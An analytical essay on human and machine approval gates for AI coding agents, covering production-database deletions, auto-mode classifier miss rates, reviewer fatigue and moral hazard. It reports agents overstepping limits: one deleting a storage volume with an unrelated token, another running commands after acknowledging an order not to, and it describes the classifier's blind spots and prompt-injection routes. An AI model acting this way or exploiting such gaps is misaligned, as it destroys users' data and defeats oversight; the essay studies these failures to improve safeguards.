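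The best argument for Crane's rule is that the hosting platform can enforce it regardless of which model or coding tool the customer uses. Destructive operations are also rare enough in most companies that people might read each request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fresh confirmation for every such operation, even if earlier ones went well. In the migration, a text message that names the production database would probably stop an engineer who had meant to use staging. It would not save the missing numbers, because the engineer asked for the migration and expects it to delete the old column, so the request looks correct.

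**Approval rules should depend on an action's reversibility and impact.** *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with an "action guard". Its developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Uploading a file always is, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button might be, since it could open a menu or buy a plane ticket, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user.

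*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which concerns computer-security teams, also uses three tiers but treats the middle one differently. Reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, run once a second model has checked the reasoning. An analyst must approve irreversible steps, in which the paper includes disconnecting a machine from the network.

The formula leads to sorting actions because nobody can measure *p* well, but an engineer can usually say in advance whether an action is reversible and roughly how much damage it could do. The labels are hard to assign, though. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes and treats merging code as partly reversible and deploying to production as irreversible. Yet companies often roll back deployments, and merging a migration can destroy data if the company's software deploys merged code automatically. *L3M* (2026)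 takes a more cautious approach, grading each tool by the least reversible thing it can do and treating any ungraded capability as irreversible.

It also matters who assigns actions to approval tiers. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), the main agent does this according to each action's type, severity, confidence and reversibility. An agent that mistakes production for staging could then put a deletion in a tier that needs no approval, so the same mistake could both lead to the deletion and let it skip review. Labels that developers set in advance avoid this, provided they describe the command correctly.

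Sorting works about as well as Crane's rule for the migration and interrupts the engineer less. The first two steps run freely, switching the application might need a machine check, and removing the column waits for a person. If the agent bundles all four steps into one script, the cautious default in *L3M* would make the whole script wait, but the reviewer would still have no sign that 3,000 numbers are missing.

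**Plan approval.** Mozannar and colleagues also have the user edit and accept a written plan before the agent starts. They argue that correcting a misunderstanding at this point is much easier than correcting it after hours of work. People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were probably inconvenient rather than dangerous, so the gap doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions.

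An engineer who reads the migration plan might notice that it removes the old column on the same day and ask the agent to keep the column for a month. This is better than any intervention available at the final prompt, because somebody is likely to report a missing phone number during that month. But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do, and PocketOS's agent deleted a volume to get around a problem it met along the way. A deployer who relies on plans therefore also needs to require approval for irreversible steps outside the plan. Magentic-UI has both plan review and this kind of approval.

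**A machine reviewer could decide most cases.** Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. A classifier checks each tool call and tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic argues that the classifier catches more than a typical user does and does not tire. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, though some of it is from outside testers.

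This rule also lets machine reviewers cover many modest risks that are not worth paying a person to check. Suppose a machine review costs five cents per action and catches 89 per cent of harmful actions, and wrongful blocks add another 20 cents. By the formula, the review would be worth having even when the ability to undo actions has cut the loss to $2,000, because it saves 89 cents per action. A human review at $15 would not be worth having.

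Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include this migration. The recommendation works only if the user knows the change will reach production. An engineer who believes the agent is connected to staging has no reason to leave auto mode, so the classifier would have to catch the mistake. The classifier would probably let the faulty copy through too, because the user asked the agent to remove the old column.

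**A deployer can also withhold destructive permissions from the agent**, as Grigorev did when he decided to run such commands himself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how a company called Dayos does this for internal IT requests. Its agent handles the simplest 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer. For the next 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10 per cent, which include production deployments and permission changes, though Dayos plans to reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

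This is the safest rule if the engineer has confused staging with production, because the agent cannot remove a production column. But it makes extra work for people, and the restrictions need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem with sandboxes, isolated environments in which an agent can do little damage, because developers have to configure each new capability. The rule helps with the missing numbers only if the engineer checks the agent's work, since pasting the agent's last command into a terminal without checking the copy will lose the same 3,000 numbers.

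Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as they hand over more control. They are concerned about systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. The PocketOS case lends their argument some support. The agent reached the storage volume with a token created for managing web domains. Nobody had thought to restrict that route, and an agent that can write any program has many like it.

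Their rule is an incomplete guide to everyday decisions, though. It would forbid an agent that could redesign and run the migration with no human limits, but a supervised agent could comply with it under any of the other five rules. The company would still have to decide which of the four steps should wait for approval.

None of these rules reliably prevents the loss of the missing numbers, because they mostly set when a person reviews the work without specifying what the reviewer is shown. An approval request that reported 100,000 numbers in the old column and 97,000 in the new table would probably have prevented it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes tying each approval to the evidence that the reviewer saw and to the exact steps it covers. It also keeps the credential for the final action away from the agent, which could otherwise go ahead while the reviewer was still reading. The best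 arrangement for this migration combines several of the rules. The engineer approves a plan that keeps the old column for a month, and removing it then requires a separate approval that shows both counts.

### What official guidance recommends

Governments mostly favour sorting actions by whether they need approval. Singapore's IMDA, which revised its framework in May and June 2026, advises companies to require approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data or making payments, unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's task, and any limits users set for themselves. IMDA gives deleting a database as an example of a step that should need approval even when the agent otherwise works alone.

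The Singapore framework covers what approval should look like in more detail than most. IMDA wants requests to be short and clear about the risk. It suggests letting people edit a complicated plan instead of only accepting or refusing it, and asking for a written reason when the stakes are high. Where possible, it prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt. One of its case studies is Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which reads files freely but asks before editing them. Approval to edit lasts for one session. Approval for a shell command can be permanent for a project, although a suspicious variation triggers a new request. Permanent approval reduces the number of prompts, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for fresh confirmation of each destructive operation.

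The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, says that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval and should not delegate that decision to the agent. The agencies want checkpoints where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions of moderate stakes, and requiring a human's approval as well when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents adds less protection than it appears to if they all run on similar models and make the same mistakes.

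The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In the formula, these correspond to *L*, *p* and how far undo reduces *L*. The classification omits the catch rate and the cost of a review, so an organisation could follow it and still create more gates than its staff can attend to. IMDA comes closer to addressing this problem. It acknowledges that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale and recommends checking whether reviewers still reject anything.

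Australia's guidance for its own government agencies is similar but less specific. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for ways for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and for safeguards that agents cannot bypass. None of this guidance gives a threshold in dollars or probabilities, and private companies are free to ignore most of it.

IMDA also recommends that the system deny an action by default when nobody answers the approval request. For the migration, this does almost no harm, since the old column stays in place until the engineer wakes up. But if a security team's agent asks to disconnect an infected machine at three in the morning and nobody responds, denial leaves the machine connected while the attack spreads. The team has to either pay someone to review requests overnight or decide in advance that the agent can disconnect infected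 machines without approval.

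## Why would anyone skip a gate that is worth having?

A gate can save far more than it costs and still look like a bad deal to the company that has to install it. The rule *p* · *q* · *L* > *c* counts the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A deployer that looks only at its own accounts will count just its share of the loss, *s*, and will install the gate only when

*s* · *p* · *q* · *L* > *c*.

In the invented example, where one database change in 2,000 would cause a $200,000 loss, a $15 review prevents an average of $90 in losses per change. But a deployer that bears 10 per cent of the loss saves only $9 from the review, so skipping it leaves the deployer $6 better off and costs everyone else $81. The deployer would have to bear more than one sixth of the loss ($15 out of $90) to gain from the gate.

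A deployer is slow to learn from experience that skipping the gate is a mistake. If it makes twenty changes a week without review, it has about a 59 per cent chance of getting through a year without destroying anything, and it saves $15,600 on reviews over that year.

The break-even share of the loss depends on the review's catch rate and cost. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful changes, the share rises to 30 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, even a deployer that bears the entire loss should skip the review, so a missing gate is not proof of moral hazard. A machine review that catches 89 per cent and costs 25 cents, including the cost of wrongful blocks, is worthwhile to anyone who bears more than about 0.3 per cent of the loss. Such a review could remove most of the incentive problem, provided it catches as much in production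 as it did in the test.

The person deciding may also bear only part of the consequences. An engineer who waits for approval loses an afternoon, while the loss of a database falls on the company, and this leads to too few gates. A security manager who would be blamed for a deletion but isn't affected by the delay has the opposite bias, and may demand gates that cost more than they save. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) observes that organisations keep human sign-off so that someone remains accountable for an agent's costly mistakes. It proposes calling for review only when that would reduce the expected insurance claim by more than the review costs. But a claim usually covers only part of a loss, so an insurer that followed this rule would also ignore the part the customer bears.

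The incentive to take care is even weaker when several parties could each have prevented the same accident. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains Bengt Holmström's 1982 finding that people who share a result and can hide their effort tend to do too little, and that no way of dividing the result among them generally solves the problem. Suppose PocketOS, Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic each bore a quarter of a loss like the one in the example. None of them would pay $30 for a precaution that prevented $90 of expected loss, because each would save only $22.50. If one company bore the whole loss, it would have a good reason to take care, but the other three would have none. Monitoring can help, as can penalties that the four companies pay to someone outside the group.

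### Who takes the risk and who is left with the loss

*On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy* applies moral hazard to machines that make safety-critical decisions. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, three engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote the paper in 2020. They distinguish between shifting a risk from one party to another and shifting it from people to the machine.

Their example of shifting a risk to another party is a shop that sells a drone to a schoolboy and assures him it is safe, despite knowing that it often loses its navigation signal. The drone falls on a flute player in a parade. If the shop had sold the drone "as is", admitted the known faults and refused responsibility in advance, they would not call it moral hazard. Strictly, the story is more about hidden information before a sale, which economists call adverse selection, than about hidden carelessness afterwards. The two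 often occur together in software, where a vendor knows about existing faults and also decides how hard to look for new ones.

People shift risk to a machine when they trust it enough to take more chances around it. A pedestrian might step in front of self-driving cars because they have always stopped before. Similarly, an engineer who has watched an AI agent run a hundred harmless migrations might not read the next one. This probably isn't moral hazard in the economist's sense, because a pedestrian who wrongly expects the car to stop has made a mistake and bears the whole injury. Morris and colleagues describe their paper as speculative and don't try to measure how common either problem is.

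Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, trace the chain of delegation from a person or company down to the software. They argue that human oversight is costly and becomes harder when an AI agent passes parts of a task to other agents that its user never deals with. In one of their examples, an American court case decided in 2023, a man hired a law firm whose lawyers delegated some of their research to ChatGPT, which invented several precedents. The judge punished the lawyers and the firm, but OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, bore no responsibility. When an agent works on a production database, the chain usually includes at least four relationships in which one side can take too little care at the other's expense.

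Vendors of models and coding tools decide how thoroughly to test their guardrails and which settings new users get. Deployers can read the documentation but usually can't see the tests. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor team member later admitted to "a critical bug" in the mode that should have restrained the agent. Crane chose this example to build a case against Cursor, but it does show a fault that customers could hardly have found before it hurt one of them. The deployer and its customers then bear the loss because, as Xu and colleagues note, providers often disclaim responsibility for the further damage a failure causes.

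Vendors can't see everything either, such as whether a customer has left a powerful token where an agent can read it. Gabison and Xian suggest that providers resist liability because they can't anticipate how people will use their agents. They also point out that users may be unable to recognise or correct a defect in an agent, which is an argument for leaving more of the loss with the provider.

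A hosting platform decides what happens when a program asks it to delete something. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab includes some of the code behind Railway's delayed deletions. That code could delete a volume immediately or after a delay. Customers who saw the delay on the website had no reason to suspect that the API lacked it, and a deletion through the API left them and their own customers with the loss. Railway did document a warning about backups, and on that point it is closer to the honest "as is" seller in the NASA paper.

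The deployer's customers can't see its tokens or backups, and Crane writes that some of the rental businesses cannot operate without PocketOS's software. Their dependence made the outage more harmful and probably made it harder for them to leave afterwards, which weakens one of the main penalties for a careless deployer. A small company also can't lose more than it has. If its assets are worth $20,000, it can bear at most a tenth of a $200,000 loss, even if the loss ruins it.

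In a company that deploys an agent, an engineer can choose the agent's permission mode while the employer sees only the finished work. According to Anthropic, the payroll-software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Employers can prevent this by having administrators set one mode for the whole organisation. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

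Engineers may also bear more of the loss than their contracts suggest. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people blame the human in a human-AI team more heavily because they see the AI as having less autonomy. If that is right, an engineer whose agent deletes a database can't expect to avoid blame by pointing to the agent, and the lawyers who relied on ChatGPT were still held responsible.

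### How often people remove the checks

Many users of Claude Code have turned off some of its checks. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and 62 per cent of users had ever used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. About 5 per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or call a hosting platform's API, so Anthropic treats the interpreter rules as almost equivalent to allowing everything. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

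These figures show that people often skip human approval when it interrupts them, but they are weak evidence about production. Someone who bypasses permissions in a disposable test environment risks almost nothing. The 62 per cent includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. And if people catch as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's study suggests, users who switched off approval requests may have lost little protection.

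The gain in speed could be large. Anthropic says that at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests (code changes submitted for merging into the main version). Anthropic doesn't claim to have run an experiment, so busy developers may have been quicker to adopt auto mode. The comparison also doesn't show what a company gains by having no gate, because auto mode still sends actions to a machine reviewer.

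Managers can create the same pressure across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

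The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so the average load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The officer's chosen measure included the extra output but not these changes in review.

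The details suggest that the amount of work outgrew the number of people available to check it, which is a more specific cause than the company rewarding only speed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers don't seem to have become lazier. Management had set a target that would greatly increase the work without a matching increase in reviewers. The announcement of that target may have mattered less than the AI tools, because output didn't jump when the officer announced it. Output rose as individual developers started using AI and then used it more.

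The change may not have done much harm either. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that their measures miss outages and slow deterioration. Their study covers code review at one firm with unlimited AI budgets. Engineers can often reverse a bad code change, so a firm that relaxes code review may still guard its production database closely.

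### Moral hazard or a mistake?

Moral hazard doesn't easily explain Crane's case, because a founder who could lose his customers and perhaps his company seems to bear far more than a sixth of the loss. He may just not have known that the gate was missing.

In the formula, underestimating the risk has the same effect as bearing less of the loss, so it is hard to tell which one led a deployer to skip the gate. A deployer that bears the whole loss but thinks accidents are ten times rarer than they are values the review at $9 and skips it. So does one that judges the risk correctly but bears a tenth of the loss. The two effects also combine. A deployer that bears half the loss and underestimates the risk by a factor of four values the review at $11.25 and skips it, though neither problem alone would have made it do so.

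Present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort and expense, can have the same result. Someone may intend to replace a powerful token next week but put it off every week because the work would interrupt something urgent. In the example, present bias alone would explain a missing gate only if it shrank the future loss to less than a sixth of its real size, which is extreme. But a deployer that bears a quarter of the loss would value the review at $22.50, and discounting that by 40 per cent brings it down to $13.50, less than the review costs.

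Moral hazard also differs from a plain externality, a cost that falls on people outside the arrangement. The rental businesses had a contract with PocketOS. If they could have checked its precautions, they might have demanded better ones or chosen another supplier, so it matters that they couldn't. The renters waiting at the counter had no contract with PocketOS, and most had probably never heard of it, so showing them its security settings would have changed nothing.

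| Explanation | Why the gate is missing | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Others bear part of the loss and can't see how careful the deployer is | Bearing more of the loss, or letting customers verify the gate |
| Plain externality | The loss falls on people who have no dealings with the deployer | Bearing more of the loss |
| Ignorance or misjudged risk | The deployer thinks the accident is impossible or rarer than it is | Accurate information |
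| Present bias | The deployer keeps postponing a gate it wants | A gate that is on by default, or a commitment made in advance |

Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could compare how the same engineers set an agent's permissions on their own data and on someone else's. The engineers know equally well how agents behave in both cases, so if they are more careful with their own data, their share of the loss probably matters. Researchers could also tell a random half of a platform's customers exactly what each of their tokens can delete. If those customers quickly replaced the powerful ones, ignorance would be a large part of the problem. To detect present bias, a platform could ask deployers to agree now to a gate that starts in three months. Someone who only dislikes today's interruption might well agree, but someone who expects others to bear the loss has little more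 reason to accept a delayed gate than an immediate one.

Anthropic may already have the records to test whether people skip approval because their employer would bear the loss. If they bypass permissions as often on personal projects as on their employers' systems, that can't be the main reason. Anthropic's published figures don't separate the two kinds of work.

### Which explanation fits which case

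Ignorance is a better explanation than moral hazard for why PocketOS stored the token. Crane writes that if he had known what it could do, "we would never have stored it". Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, an angry post on a personal website, rejects this defence. He argues that the documentation described the different levels of access, and that PocketOS would have stored the token anyway because it needed one for routine work. He thinks the real mistake was letting the agent read the file. But Alvim guessed from the documentation and the published command that the token covered one workspace, when according to Abdelwahab it covered the whole account. Alvim had less information than Crane, but his wrong guess suggests that a customer could easily have misjudged the token's access.

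Alvim has a stronger argument about backups. A company doesn't need to understand Railway's tokens to know that it should keep a copy of its data elsewhere, and he points out that PocketOS would have been in the same trouble if Railway had gone out of business. Crane may have wrongly believed that Railway's backups were enough, or he may have felt less urgency about an outside copy because he didn't expect to pay for everything his customers lost. Crane's published statements don't show which explanation is right.

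Grigorev's loss of his own course database looks more like error than moral hazard. His students would have lost coursework too, but he had little to gain by risking his own business. The developer whose database Claude Opus 5 destroyed in July 2026 also seems to have suffered the loss directly. These cases show that production data can be lost without much moral hazard, but not that moral hazard is rare, because the people most willing to describe an accident in public may be those who harmed mainly themselves.

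Lemkin doesn't fit any of these explanations, because he wanted a gate that Replit didn't offer. The better question is why Replit hadn't already separated development and production databases by default, when its customers could not easily judge the risk. Both Replit and Railway moved to fix their products within days of a public failure. Railway almost certainly knew that people delete things by accident, because its website already had a safeguard against it.

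The hosting platforms are therefore the closest match to moral hazard among the published cases, though there is an innocent explanation for Railway. According to Abdelwahab, automated scripts had long relied on Railway's API to carry out commands immediately, so a delay might have seemed more likely to break customers' software than to save their data. The company may have revised its estimate of the risk only when an agent used the API to delete a database. Railway learned of the danger from the same publicity that showed its customers the protection was missing, so the speed of the repair doesn't indicate which prompted it.

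The Amazon outage is the hardest to classify. The engineer may have kept the excessive permissions for convenience, at the company's risk, or may not have known about them. Amazon responded by making peer review compulsory, which would be sensible in either case because a second person can notice mistakes and discourage shortcuts.

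## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch the dangerous ones?

Amazon's mandatory peer review prevents a deletion only if the second engineer notices that something is wrong. The most direct evidence on whether people notice is Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which human testers stopped only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did nothing harmful.

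Just 143 testers refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110.

With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two percentage points in either direction, but it is less clear what the figure measures. Approval fatigue may explain why the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 to 5 per cent after 50 prompts, especially as the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command was swapped in at a random point. People who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even the fresh testers missed about 83 per cent of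 the dangerous commands, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the failure.

A catch rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. The dangerous commands were also meant to look dangerous. An approval prompt for the request that destroyed PocketOS's database would have contained the word "delete", but perhaps nothing to show that the volume held production data. People might do even worse with commands like that, and so might the classifier.

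### Why a tester had little reason to read

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the experiment. A more specific weakness is that the testers had no data of their own in the test environment, and some may have reasoned, correctly, that a destructive command there would hurt nobody. Knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful, but they didn't know which mistakes would count.

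Moral hazard also affects individual approvals. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes a minute, which the reader values at $1, and raises the chance of stopping a harmful action from 13.6 to 90 per cent. For a database change with an expected loss of $100, careful reading prevents about $76 of loss. Anyone who bears more than 1.3 per cent of the loss gains by reading, but a tester bears none of it and so has no financial reason to read carefully.

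Trivial prompts greatly weaken the incentive to read carefully. In the earlier example, an agent proposed five risky changes a day and 95 minor ones. If all 100 produce similar-looking prompts, careful reading prevents an average loss of only $4 per prompt, so it is worth a reader's minute only if the reader bears more than a quarter of the loss. An engineer who might be embarrassed or dismissed over a deletion could easily bear 1.3 per cent of the loss, but probably not 25 per cent. The same engineer could therefore have good reason to read carefully when prompted only about the five risky changes, but to approve without reading when prompted about all 100.

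So the 13.6 per cent catch rate is probably too low for a founder guarding his own customer records, but it may be about right for someone clearing prompts on an employer's system late in the day. Researchers could test this by promising half the testers a bonus and withdrawing it from anyone who approved a destructive command. If the testers with a bonus caught far more, low stakes would explain much of the result. If they did no better, the prompts or the limits of human attention would be more likely causes.

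### What happens in real use

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the August post. Anthropic had reported 93 per cent in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. This is plausible, especially as so many users switch the prompts off when they can, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and no others would approve 99.95 per cent. Users refuse sixty times as many prompts as that reviewer would, presumably because the agent often makes harmless mistakes.

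Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

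These sessions involved real work, which makes them more relevant than the experiment, but nobody assigned users to a mode. Anthropic had already advised in March against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval, and that alone could produce more serious harm in manually approved sessions. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand whenever a session touches production infrastructure.

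The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flag a session partly because the classifier blocked something in it, the auto mode group will include many sessions in which nothing harmful ran. The grader could distort it too, because a language model reading the record later may miss the same harms that another missed as they happened. These problems don't show that manual approval was safer. The direction of the gap agrees with the experiment, but its size deserves little weight, and both percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

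### How the machine reviewer decides

Auto mode allows some actions without checking them. An agent can read files and search text, and it can edit files inside the project folder, since version control normally keeps the earlier text. Shell commands, requests to outside services and most other actions go to the classifier, which is a language model.

As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reconsiders the action step by step and makes the final decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds the output of earlier commands, because an attacker can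 plant instructions there.

The classifier was not given the output of earlier commands, so it could not detect that a database was in production if the only sign of this appeared there. Anthropic has since given it more context in some cases, such as the state of a code repository before a command that would discard unsaved work.

In March, the quick first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of a set of real dangerous actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, too many for people who want to work without interruption. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. The set contained only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks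 an agent to "clean up the PR" has not obviously agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode in April on 128 ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the possible damage was not. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the dangerous actions, partly because its classifier never checks edits to project files, which made up more than a third of all the actions. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones. The paper attributes the difference from Anthropic's figures to its harder tasks and does not treat it as a contradiction.

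Anthropic later strengthened the classifier, partly through a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier had missed. After the changes, Apollo tested auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. These figures come from Anthropic's account, and the 7 per cent is probably a little low because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied.

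| Test of auto mode | What it had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate*, April 2026 | Dangerous actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
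| Apollo's retest, as Anthropic reports it | Synthetic attacks, after the changes | 7% |

A deployer therefore can't assume an 89 per cent catch rate for its own systems. The rate depends on what share of the dangerous commands look dangerous, and an agent that mistakes production for staging can produce a command that looks routine.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a well-known blog, pointed out the day after the August announcement that the classifier still let 11 per cent through. He agrees that constant prompts don't make people safe, and he thinks auto mode is better. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a helper program that actually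 steals data. The command looks like ordinary setup, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can do harm.

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its current models in auto mode. Only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded when the same test ran with permission checks switched off, so this is a strong result for the models but little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

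Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes by hand, even though it has just reported a low catch rate for human reviewers. The March post offers a way to reconcile the two. In it, Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment measured how people in general respond to a stream of prompts, whereas Kunsman chooses a few sessions in which he expects trouble and can see what he might break. Nobody has published his catch rate, but he has better reasons to read the prompts than the testers had.

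The advice depends on users remembering to switch out of auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November.

### What older research predicts

In a 2010 review of research on people who supervise machines, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described two related failures. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because other work competes for attention. Automation bias means letting a machine's advice replace one's own judgement, so that people overlook problems the machine doesn't flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners. Practice does not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions do not reliably prevent automation bias.

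The testers' situation fits this description fairly well. They had a coding task to finish, and the prompts interrupted it. An agent that asks to run a command is, in effect, recommending it. The review draws heavily on studies of aviation and similar work, so it can't show how often people catch dangerous database commands, but it gives little reason to hope that a training course would fix the problem.

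It also casts doubt on the value of having a person check commands after a machine reviewer. The calculation that testers would raise the combined catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent assumed that they would behave as they did in the experiment, where they did not see the classifier's verdict. Someone who knows that a classifier has already approved a command may read it even less carefully.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because an agency can justify a faulty system by pointing to the official who supposedly checks it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they depend on it.

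Green's argument applies to much of the guidance on AI agents, which recommends where companies should put an approval step but doesn't require them to show that the step catches anything. Singapore's IMDA at least suggests checking whether reviewers still reject requests, but a reviewer can reject plenty of harmless requests and miss the dangerous one. A company could instead copy Anthropic's method by occasionally showing its reviewers a dangerous request that would do nothing if approved, and counting how many refuse it. Green's pessimism may be too strong for databases, though. He was concerned with decisions about people's lives, in which the right answer is often disputed, whereas a reviewer can check whether a table still holds 100,000 rows.

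Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" concerns who gets blamed after a reviewer fails. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. In her account, this protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

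An engineer who approves two hundred harmless commands and then one that destroys a database could be blamed for the loss. The log will record the approval, but it may not record that the prompt never mentioned production or that the engineer had been answering prompts for hours. Kunsman accepts the responsibility: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable for someone who chose his controls and uses them carefully, but much less reasonable for someone whose employer requires hundreds of approvals a day.

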